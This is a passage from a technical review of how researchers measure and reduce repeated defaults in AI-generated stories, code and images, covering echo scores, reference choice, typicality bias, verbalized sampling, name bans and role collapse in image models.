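The judge's mistakes matter even more for rare events. Suppose the patient dies in 0.5% of stories, and a judge detects 95% of these deaths but also reports a death in 2% of the stories where the patient survives. The judge will report deaths in about 2.5% of all stories, five times the true rate, and about four in five of these reports will be wrong. A person should read every story flagged for a rare and serious event.

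Small checks leave a lot of uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the results of two conditions separately, with 48 checked items for each. The interval for the difference between the conditions ran from −0.15 to 0.20, so it didn't show which was higher. A study that compares models or languages may need a separate check for each, because a judge that is accurate on English stories may make more mistakes on Spanish ones.

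### Choosing a reference

The distance of 0.15 depends on using 0.60 as the reference share. The table compares the same 150 male doctors with four references. All the shares are invented.

| Reference | Men in the reference | Model's share minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of men and women | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| Working doctors in one country | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| What people say when asked to imagine a doctor | 0.70 | +0.05 |
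| Doctors in stories written by people | 0.80 | −0.05 |

The model has too many male doctors by the first three references, which include real hospitals, and too few by the last, human fiction. Anyone who reports that the model is biased should say which comparison they mean and why it is the right one. For example, real doctors are a reasonable reference for pictures in a careers leaflet, but someone who wants the leaflet to encourage girls might prefer equal numbers.

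*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as the difference between an attribute's observed share and its share in an "ideal reference distribution", which someone has to choose. The same difference can be calculated for the training data. If the reference is an equal split, and men are 70% of the doctors in the training data and 75% in the output, the training data differs from the reference by 20 percentage points and the output by 25, so most of the model's departure from an equal split was already in the training data.

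The choice of reference can even change whether a fix counts as an improvement. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) reports a test of two image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Kandinsky, on pictures of computer programmers. Making the programmers' clothes more varied is an improvement if the goal is for every kind of clothing to be equally common. But it moved the models further from a reference set of 48 pictures from Google Images, in which programmers mostly wore informal clothes.

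Search results aren't a random sample of programmers, and 48 pictures is a small number. If the reference share of 0.60 for doctors came from 29 men in 48 pictures, its 95% interval would run from 0.46 to 0.73. The model's share is about 0.15 higher, a difference that could then plausibly be due to chance even if every picture were coded correctly.

References for events are harder to find than for people. Official statistics may count doctors by gender, but they don't record how often a receptionist is rude or a patient leaves relieved. For many slots, the best available reference is what people write in response to the same request. Researchers should choose the reference before looking at the results because, with four to choose from, they can probably find one that supports their expectations.

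### How often a model repeats a plot element

All of these measures require a list of slots, so they miss any repeated details that nobody thought to list. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) call such repetitions echoes and propose a score for finding them.

Xu and colleagues' best example is a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. They had GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from the man's question, and none resembled Kafka's ending. In 50 continuations, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and in another 18 the second right. A bakery served as a landmark in 16. Any one of these continuations would seem reasonable, and a reader would notice the repetition only after seeing several. Xu and colleagues didn't ask 100 people to continue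 the story, so we don't know how often people would write "second left".

Their Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind") measures how rarely the model repeats each part of a story. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the story into segments s₁, s₂, …, sₙ.
2. Cut the story off after segment j and have the model write K alternative continuations from there. Do this for every j. Xu and colleagues used K = 20.
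3. For each later segment sᵢ, have a judge decide whether each continuation contains a similar piece of plot, ignoring details like names. The share that do is the echo probability pᵢⱼ.
4. Combine the echo probabilities into a score for the segment:

SGᵢ = −Σ λʲ log pᵢⱼ / Σ λʲ, where both sums run from j = 1 to i − 1.

The logarithm is natural, and a high score means that the plot element is rare. The constant λ is 0.9, so echoes count for more when the model has been given less of the story. If a model produces the same event from the opening alone, the event can't depend on anything that happened after the opening.

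Suppose, to take an invented case, that the third segment of a story is a nurse calling the patient in. Of 20 continuations written after the first segment, 5 include this event, so p₃₁ = 0.25. Of 20 written after the second, 10 do, so p₃₂ = 0.5. The score is

SG₃ = (0.9 × 1.39 + 0.81 × 0.69) / (0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 1.06.

An event that appears in every continuation scores 0. Swapping the two probabilities would give a score of 1.02, so the weighting makes only a small difference here.

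The score is undefined for an event that appears in none of the continuations, because zero has no logarithm. Xu and colleagues apparently replaced zero with one in a million, since the highest score in their example is 13.82, the negative logarithm of that number. An event found in 1 of 20 continuations each time scores 3.0, and one found in none scores 13.8, so a story's average depends heavily on how many of its segments have no echo.

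Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 100 stories, half from a Reddit forum where people write stories to prompts and half from Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. The human stories scored significantly higher than the models' in both sets, by more than 6 points for Llama 3. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points on the Wikipedia set and 1.6 on the Reddit set, so the two models shared many plot elements.

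In nine of Llama 3's stories, the score also had a correlation of 0.55 with four people's average rating of how surprising each segment was. By comparison, one person's ratings had a correlation of only 0.38 to 0.49 with the average of the other three. The evidence for using GPT-4 as the judge is weaker. Its decisions about whether two pieces of plot matched had a correlation of 0.85 with people's, but on only 20 pairs, and the people agreed only fairly well with one another. Still, measures based on shared words did much worse, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.33.

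The score is expensive because every cut needs its own continuations. A story of 10 segments takes 910 model calls, which cost about $7 with GPT-4.1. Using fewer continuations would save money but miss rarer echoes. In one test, Xu and colleagues built a story piece by piece, generating 100 versions of each segment and keeping the one with the highest score. The story matched the human level when they scored it with 20 continuations. When they used 100 continuations, it scored 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt.

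The comparison with people is also somewhat one-sided, because a human story scores high if a model rarely writes anything like it, even if other people often write similar stories. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, also compared human stories with each other. They criticise the Sui Generis score for using only short segments instead of the whole story.

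D K and Hatzel used 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A judge chose which of two stories was closer to a third. In one version, GPT-5 split each story into themes, actions and outcomes, and another model measured how similar these were. This method agreed with people on 82% of a sample of 100 comparisons, while two people agreed with each other on 86%.

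For most of the larger models, the judge chose the option from the same model as the first story 80% to 90% of the time. When different people wrote the first story and one of the options, the judge chose the human option only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Because the human stories came from different authors, the result doesn't show that models repeat themselves more than a single author does. But millions of people use the same few models, so many authors are the right comparison for the variety of stories those people will read.

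### When every output agrees

A model can give the same answer every time even when the request allows others. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this on requests for computer code, because a researcher can run two programs on the same inputs and compare their behavior without a judge.

Richter and Papadakis used versions of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, whose descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task at temperature 0.8. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on the tests. They call this semantic collapse.

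Collapse does harm when the model's default isn't what the user wanted, and for 23% to 55% of the flawed tasks, all ten programs behaved the same way and were wrong. Even the original descriptions left some gaps. In one, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the correct answer under the tests was the largest whole number.

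This is a problem for tools that ask the user a question only when a model's answers differ. When Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini, it returned a wrong program without asking a question for 11% to 50% of the flawed tasks, depending on the set. The effect of vague descriptions varied, and on a set of harder competition problems they hardly changed how often the model settled on a wrong answer.

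Ten matching outputs are also weak evidence that the model would never do anything else. If k outputs all agree, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a different one is below

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If all ten outputs agree, the 95% upper bound on the rate of other outcomes is about 26%. With 200 outputs it is 1.5%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300. For stories, agreement also depends on how they are coded, because 200 stories about visits that all end with "the patient goes home" may include both relieved and frightened patients.

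Low entropy therefore shows that a model has a strong default, but not why it has one. Researchers have to read the request to find out whether it left the slot open. They could also ask several people what they would expect from the request.

### Testing many patterns at once

A study with 20 slot values, three languages and five models produces 300 shares to compare with a reference. Even if the models matched the reference everywhere, about 15 comparisons would show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5% level. Testing only events found in at least a quarter of the stories, the threshold Bower and colleagues used for their norms, would reduce the number of comparisons, but it would leave out rare events that may be harmful.

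One solution is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real. If V is the number of false patterns in a report and R the total number,

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)].

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, applied this to automated searches, in which one model proposes patterns in another's behaviour and tests them. Two of their tasks were to find defaults in pictures, specifically when an image model favours cats of a certain colour and when it makes people right-handed too often. Without statistical tests, five existing search methods had average false discovery rates of about 40% to 95% across all tasks. The searching model had apparently reported patterns on the basis of a few striking examples.

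Madras and colleagues first added a correction called eBH to these methods. The search uses half of its outputs to propose patterns and the other half to test them. Each test gives a p-value, which the method converts into an e-value, E = κp^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. If there is no real pattern, E is at most 1 on average, so a large E is evidence that the pattern is real. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and 0.0001 gives 50.

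To keep the false discovery rate below α, the method ranks the K e-values from largest to smallest and reports the top k, where k is the largest number for which

k × E₍ₖ₎ ≥ K / α.

Suppose a search tests ten patterns with α = 0.1, so the right-hand side is 100. If the largest e-values are 60, 55 and 20 and the rest are below 5, multiplying the first three by their ranks gives 60, 110 and 60. The second product exceeds 100 and no later one does, so the search reports the top two patterns. The first pattern wouldn't have passed on its own, but it passes because the evidence for the second is also strong.

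This caution reduced the number of confirmed patterns by 36% on average. Madras and colleagues therefore developed DISCO, which tests each pattern in rounds and multiplies the e-values. Its final threshold depends on how many patterns it tested, not on a maximum set in advance. The table gives the average number of patterns per search and how many of these held up in 100 new outputs.

| Search method | Cat colours: reported | Cat colours: confirmed | Right-handedness: reported | Right-handedness: confirmed |
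|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 9.2 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Investigator agent | 9.2 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| DISCO | 6.8 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 13.2 |

Some of the unconfirmed patterns may be real but too small to detect in 100 outputs. A confirmed pattern may also depend on the wording of the search requests, a question Madras and colleagues left for future work.

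Researchers who read stories themselves face the same risk. If a coder notices that the receptionist is often called Linda, they need to test the pattern on new stories, because they would have noticed any other frequent name too. It also helps to state a minimum size for the pattern, such as "at least 40% of the receptionists are called Linda", because with enough stories even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

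## Why do models asked for a story keep writing the same one?

In 2026, the software engineer Daniel May noticed that several chatbots responded to "tell me a story" with similar tales about lighthouses, clockmakers and explorers, although the request leaves open who the story is about, where it takes place and what happens. One character, Elias Thorne, has since appeared in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*.

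### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, measured this repetition in four models. Three are commercial (GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5), and the fourth is a small OLMo 3 model that reasons before answering. They sent each model five requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each. This produced 20,000 stories, or 12.8 million words in total.

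Another model picked out the characters' first names, occupations and locations. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least half of the models used, then looked for the point where the words' frequencies dropped sharply. Eleven words came before the drop:

- the names Elias, Mara and Elara
- the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor
- one location, lighthouse.

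At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The 88.3% figure slightly overstates how alike the stories are, because a story that mentions a mayor counts as much as one about Elias in his lighthouse. The count also covers only people and places, so two stories about lighthouse keepers could have different plots. Checking that would take a measure of repeated plot elements, such as Xu and colleagues' echo score. Even with these limits, it is remarkable that half of all the stories contain a lighthouse.

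Hamilton and Mimno found little difference between the models in how often they used the 11 words overall. The models had different favourites, though, as these rates per million words show:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

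The name Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories and hardly ever in Claude's, but the lighthouse appears in stories from all four. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) also reports that each model family has its own recurring characters. Gemini's use of the name Aris Thorne peaked at 93% of the time, while GPT's most common name, Elara Voss, peaked at 23%.

### Looking for the lighthouse in the training data

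If models simply reproduced what is common in fiction, these words would be common in fiction too. Hamilton and Mimno compared the generated stories with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, and with the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models with public data. The rates are again per million words:

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's web data | Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data |
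|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels, and 46 times as common as in the post-training fiction. In a test of the program that separated fiction from other text, about a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were something else. The true rates in fiction may therefore be somewhat higher, but that couldn't account for differences this large.

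Novels are not an ideal reference for short stories. Hamilton and Mimno also checked 272,600 stories people posted on a Reddit forum, and only 235 (0.09%) mention a lighthouse. Those writers were responding to specific prompts, however. Nobody has asked thousands of people to "write a story" without giving them a subject. If someone did, the stories might be less varied than we expect, but it is hard to believe that half the writers would choose a lighthouse.

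Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data. At least one of the 11 words appears in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised tuning (training on example answers), 8.0% of those used for preference tuning and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning (training on rewards). The counts for these stages add up to 3,010 stories, though the paper's text gives 3,053. Both are less than 4% of the 78,958.

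About three quarters of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, or from data derived from it. Since "Elara" is almost absent from the novels, OLMo 3 probably learned the name from stories that other models had written. This could explain why models from different companies share a vocabulary, but not why the first of them began using it so often.

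The 11 words are more concentrated in the preference data, but about 70% of the stories that contain them are in the supervised data, which is much larger. This evidence doesn't fully support the summary in *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which says the study traced the recurring names, settings and professions to preference data.

Hamilton and Mimno also looked only at the preferred answer in each preference pair. Preference tuning raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so a lighthouse that appears in both does little to make the model write about lighthouses more often. If 8% of the rejected stories also contain one of the words, the preference data may have had very little effect on how often the model uses them. It would be easy to check by counting the rejected stories that contain these words.

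A more convincing test would be to remove the roughly 3,000 stories, train the model again and see whether it still writes about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain any model or generate stories with versions of OLMo from earlier stages of training. For the other three models, outsiders can't search the training data for the stories.

### How a mild preference can take over

A story that makes up a few percent of the training data can still come to dominate the output if training exaggerates small differences in probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference data does this because people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text. They call this tendency typicality bias and describe the reward that a rater gives to answer y for request x as

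r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the answer under a reference model, usually the model before preference tuning. The constant α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

Training then looks for a new distribution π with a high average reward that doesn't move too far from the reference model:

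maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL measures how far the two distributions are apart and β is the strength of the penalty. The solution is known to be

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β).

When we substitute the biased reward, the term α log π_ref turns into an extra power of π_ref, and the noise cancels because it is the same for every answer. The result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β.

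When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Zhang and colleagues point out that many answers to a creative request are about equally good, so the model's choice among them depends on how typical each one is.

Suppose a model writes about a lighthouse 3% of the time and about each of 97 other subjects 1% of the time, with only one story per subject for simplicity. With γ = 2, the lighthouse's share rises to about 8%, and with γ = 4 it rises to about 46%. A rare story can therefore become common, as long as it starts out more common than any other single story.

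Something like this may have happened in OLMo 3. Hamilton and Mimno found that its post-training data contains a lot of fan fiction about Japanese series, video games and American cartoons. If those stories are spread over many characters and settings, a generic lighthouse story could be the most probable single choice despite being rare overall. Researchers could check this by sampling stories from OLMo 3 after supervised tuning and seeing whether lighthouse stories are already slightly more common than any other kind.

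To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same request, as judged by the raters, and tested whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. Using probabilities from two base models, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

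This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. If clear writing is both more probable and more useful, some of the measured bias is a preference for clear writing. Correctness also isn't what makes a story good. Zhang and colleagues used the average log probability per token, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula for γ to predict how much a whole story's probability will change.

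In an experiment reported in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, participants read ten stories from the winners' list of a short fiction competition, along with GPT-4o's stories on the same premises. They generally enjoyed GPT-4o's stories more. Whether they also found them kitschier depended on what they meant by kitsch. The 35 participants who took it to mean emotionally charged content chose the model's story as the kitschier one in 85% of their judgements. The 22 who took it to mean bad art did so in 32%.

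Readers can enjoy a conventional story even if they recognise it as sentimental. Each lighthouse story may deserve its good rating on its own, but raters who compare two answers to one request can't see that the model has written nearly the same story for thousands of other people.

### The stage at which variety is lost

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage at which output becomes less varied depends on the model. If typicality bias were the whole explanation, this would happen mainly during preference tuning. The study compared two lines of OLMo 3 models that started from the same base model and went through the same three kinds of post-training with different data. The Think line learns to reason before it answers, while the Instruct line answers directly.

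They generated 16 outputs for each request in 15 kinds of task, including stories, summaries and mathematics, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Model line | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
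| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Both lines end up with about a third of the original variety, but nearly all of the Think line's loss happens during supervised tuning. Karouzos and colleagues suggest this is because its example answers came from only two other models, while the Instruct line's came from several sources. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't test the number of sources separately.

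Hamilton and Mimno's OLMo model also belongs to the Think line. If its stories follow the average pattern, most of the narrowing happened before preference tuning, so preference data is less likely to be the main cause. Preference tuning could still have changed which story the model writes most often without making its stories less varied overall.

Other models have followed different patterns. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, on a scale where 100% is the maximum. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning, so each stage removed about half of the remaining variety. In Jang and colleagues' random-choice tasks, OLMo 2 got worse at every stage.

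For stories, Karouzos and colleagues also calculated an effective number of different outputs, which would be 1 if all 16 stories were the same and 16 if they had nothing in common. It was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished models. Even so, another language model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. In the Think line, the stories' vocabulary became more varied as their content became more alike, so a researcher who only counted different words could conclude that the stories had become more diverse.

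Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their variety in stories, but their stories were no better than the base model's. The reinforcement learning had rewarded skills such as mathematics and coding, not storytelling. Turning off the Think models' reasoning made their stories only slightly more varied, which suggests that the reasoning doesn't cause the similarity.

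### Avoiding other kinds of story

Hamilton and Mimno also suggest that OLMo 3 may have learned in training to avoid stories with copyrighted characters or adult content, leaving generic stories about lighthouse keepers as the safest choice. Many of the stories in its post-training data contain such material, but the finished model rarely writes anything inappropriate.

Avoidance probably can't be the whole explanation. If lighthouse stories start at 3% and nothing else changes, training would have to remove about 97% of all other stories before lighthouses made up half of the remainder. Most stories aren't objectionable enough to be removed. But avoidance could combine with typicality bias, since removing some stories makes it easier for a generic one to become the most probable.

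Hamilton and Mimno didn't test this idea and left it to future work. One test would be to see whether raters or automatic reward models reject stories with famous characters more often than equally well-written stories about a lighthouse. Another would be to request a story while explicitly allowing existing characters. If the model still writes about lighthouses, copyright avoidance doesn't fully explain the repetition.

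### Asking for several stories and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. The user can also ask only for stories with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10, and lowering the threshold makes the stories more varied.

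They think this works because a narrowed model gives the most typical answer to any request. If asked for a joke about coffee, it gives one particular joke. A typical answer to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities has to contain several jokes, and ideally resembles the spread the model learned in pretraining. In a test with American states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to the states' frequencies in a large public collection of pretraining text.

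In one of their examples, each story had to start with "Without a goodbye,". In three stories written in the normal way, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, one is about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, another is about the last star going out, and the third is about a DJ who collapses during a set.

Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automatic measure. People noticed a smaller difference when they rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

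| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a simple list worked nearly as well as verbalized sampling, so most of the improvement came from asking for several at once. For stories, the list made almost no difference, but verbalized sampling helped somewhat. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The basic version of the method also lowered writing quality a little, though less in larger models.

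Other researchers have found less benefit from verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with plain lists on simple questions that have many right answers. With 100 answers, verbalized sampling's coverage of the possible answers ranged from 6 percentage points below that of plain lists to 6 points above, depending on the model and the prompt. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that the method produced single sentences instead of full stories unless the prompt specified a length.

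Changing sampling settings is another possible remedy. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling worked well together with a higher temperature. But D K and Hatzel doubt that changing only how a model picks its next token will do much for the variety of whole narratives.

### Training on a distribution that people produced

Since training narrows a model's output, training on more varied data might widen it again. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with opinion surveys and computer code. They measured variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same request match:

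C(p) = Σ p(y)², where the sum runs over every possible answer y.

Ten equally likely answers give 0.1, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 1. For a model q and a target distribution p, such as people's answers, the collision ratio is

R = C(q) / C(p).

If the ratio R is 1, the model is as varied as the target. If R is 2, its answers repeat twice as often as the target's, and it has half as many effective choices. If R is below 1, the model is more varied than it should be.

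Four small models answered questions from three large surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models gave answers that were too uniform, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 depending on the survey. After training on about 3,000 or more real answers, all four models had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. With less data, the model whose answers had started closest to people's in variety became more uniform at first, reaching a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

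For code, Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of programs, because two long programs are rarely identical. Before training, both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than those people had submitted for the same problem, while both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did. The typical ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and training on people's programs moved all four closer to 1. So low variety isn't inevitable, and a remedy that only adds variety could make some models worse.

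They also proved that a model close enough to the target must have about the right amount of variety:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q).

A model with a collision ratio of 1 could still have the wrong defaults, because the ratio, like entropy, doesn't show which values the model favours.

Skobelev and colleagues didn't test stories, which would be harder. At least 60 people in each group answered each survey question, and few story prompts have that many human responses. Someone would also have to choose which stories to use as the target, because the novels in Hamilton and Mimno's comparison would give a model different defaults from the Reddit stories.

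*CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes a method for training models to write more varied stories. With Llama 3.1 8B, variety generally rose with the number of training examples and was still rising at 12,000, the largest number tested. With the same amount of data, examples based on general requests worked better than those based only on story requests.

### What replaces a banned name

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to use the names it repeats. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) compared several ways of doing this across 20 models and 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five objects or ideas, given to the model as words or pictures.

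Their main measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, this is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1), where the sum runs over every name i.

This is the collision probability again, estimated from counts. It is the sum of two parts, one from names the model gives to at least 2% of its characters in normal use and one from all other names. The split shows whether a method makes the names more varied or just replaces one common name with another.

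Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models, although the average change could be due to chance. A ban on each model's 20 most common names nearly eliminated the old favourites, but new ones took their place:

- Gemma 3 27B replaced Tiber with Hemlock.
- Ministral 3 14B replaced Elias with Veyra.
- Qwen 3.6 35B replaced Elara with Zog.
- Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters at all, used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

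Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. Jang and colleagues saw something similar when they banned the number 42 and GPT-4o switched to 37. The effect was only partial, though, and banning the favourite names still reduced repetition by more than three quarters on average, even counting the new favourites. A more obvious drawback was that many of the new names were invented.

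Separating the name from the story gave better results. The model first wrote the story with placeholders for the characters, then suggested five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling, and a program chose one set. In the most effective version, the program also counted names and rejected any set containing a name that was too common, either in the model's normal stories or in the current run. The table shows averages across models. A name counts as real if it is in an official register of names for that language.

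| Method | Two characters share a name | Real names in English stories | Real names in German stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.3% | 52% | 43% |
| Ban on the 20 most common names | 1.6% | 20% | 9% |
| Five sets of names | 0.8% | 43% | 39% |
| Five sets of names, with counting | 0.4% | 44% | 42% |

Most of the improvement came from having the model suggest several sets of names. With placeholders alone, which the model filled in afterwards, Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models. Counting mattered most for names that were hard to remove. In stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, 9% to 12% of characters were still called Elara when the program didn't count. Counting removed the name, leaving Kaelen as the most common at 4% to 6%.

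The full method used about 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally, and it isn't clear that readers prefer the results. Three readers, including one of the researchers, compared some of the stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the new names more natural than the original ones in six of the eight comparisons with a majority choice, but found the original story more creative in seven of ten. With so few comparisons, either result could easily be due to chance.

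More varied names also don't show that the plots are more varied. A model that has stopped using the name Elias may still put its main character in a lighthouse. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues left the five objects or ideas out of the prompt, the stories became more alike regardless of how the characters got their names, and the share of near-duplicates rose from 38% to 71%. A request that says only "write a story" is therefore the hardest case.

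## When do image and video models replace the requested event with a familiar one?

Image models also produce similar images when prompts give them little to work with. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender (2025), in *An Initial Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied "default images", which closely resemble one another even though their prompts are unrelated. The researchers tried 110 prompts that the image generator Midjourney was unlikely to recognise, including made-up names, misspelt words, web addresses and Finnish words such as "hevonen" (horse).

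Midjourney returned four pictures per prompt. Two of the researchers sorted the 440 pictures by eye and found ten recurring images, one of which they named "Lady-Birdhead". Women, birds and plants were common subjects, usually in a painterly, slightly surreal style.

All the pictures came from one seed, the number that fixes the random noise a picture starts from. If the text contributes almost nothing, the same noise should lead to much the same picture, so using a single seed probably caused some of the repetition. With other seeds, the same prompt gave different pictures, but some subjects recurred, mainly women and birds. These recurring subjects are better evidence of a default than the near-identical pictures.

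When the prompt was just "hevonen", Finnish for "horse", Midjourney responded almost as if the prompt were empty and supplied nearly everything in the picture itself. When the prompt also contained familiar words, those words determined the picture, and the unknown word often had no visible effect.

Default images show what a model generates when it can interpret little of the prompt, but they are mostly portraits rather than events. Overriding, where the model replaces the requested event with a familiar one, is a stronger test of an event prior because the prompt describes a different event in words the model can interpret.

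### Reversing who does what

To test whether image models override a request with a more familiar event, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, swapped the roles in ten actions that usually go one way. A cat chasing a mouse became a mouse chasing a cat, and an astronaut riding a horse became a horse riding an astronaut. The other actions were throwing, holding, following, feeding, pulling, lifting, carrying and kissing.

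In this test, called RoleBench, five models each produced 40 pictures of every scene in both directions, or 800 pictures per model. Half came from short prompts like "A photo of one mouse chasing one cat", and half from longer ones that also described positions and facial expressions.

Malakouti and Kovashka scored the pictures with VQAScore, an automatic estimate of how likely it is that a picture shows what a text describes. If c is the prompt and c′ the same prompt with the roles swapped, the bias score is

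β = VQAScore(c′) − VQAScore(c).

A positive β means the picture fits the swapped prompt better than the one the model received. The table gives averages in percentage points.

| Model | β for the usual direction | β for the reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | −26.3 | +23.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | −29.3 | +17.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −33.6 | +20.9 |
| AuraFlow 2 | −23.6 | +10.1 |
| DALL-E 3 | −27.7 | +16.0 |

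All five models did well when the prompt described an event in its usual direction. When the prompt reversed that direction, the pictures still matched the usual event better than the requested one, a failure Malakouti and Kovashka call role collapse. SDXL's pictures for the reversed prompts scored 56.6 for the requested event and 79.7 for the usual one.

### Rarity or a common opposite

Malakouti and Kovashka argue that models fail to draw a mouse chasing a cat because the training data contains a large number of pictures in which the cat chases the mouse. The rarity of the requested event doesn't explain the failure, since mice rarely chase boys in training pictures either, and the models could draw a mouse chasing a boy.

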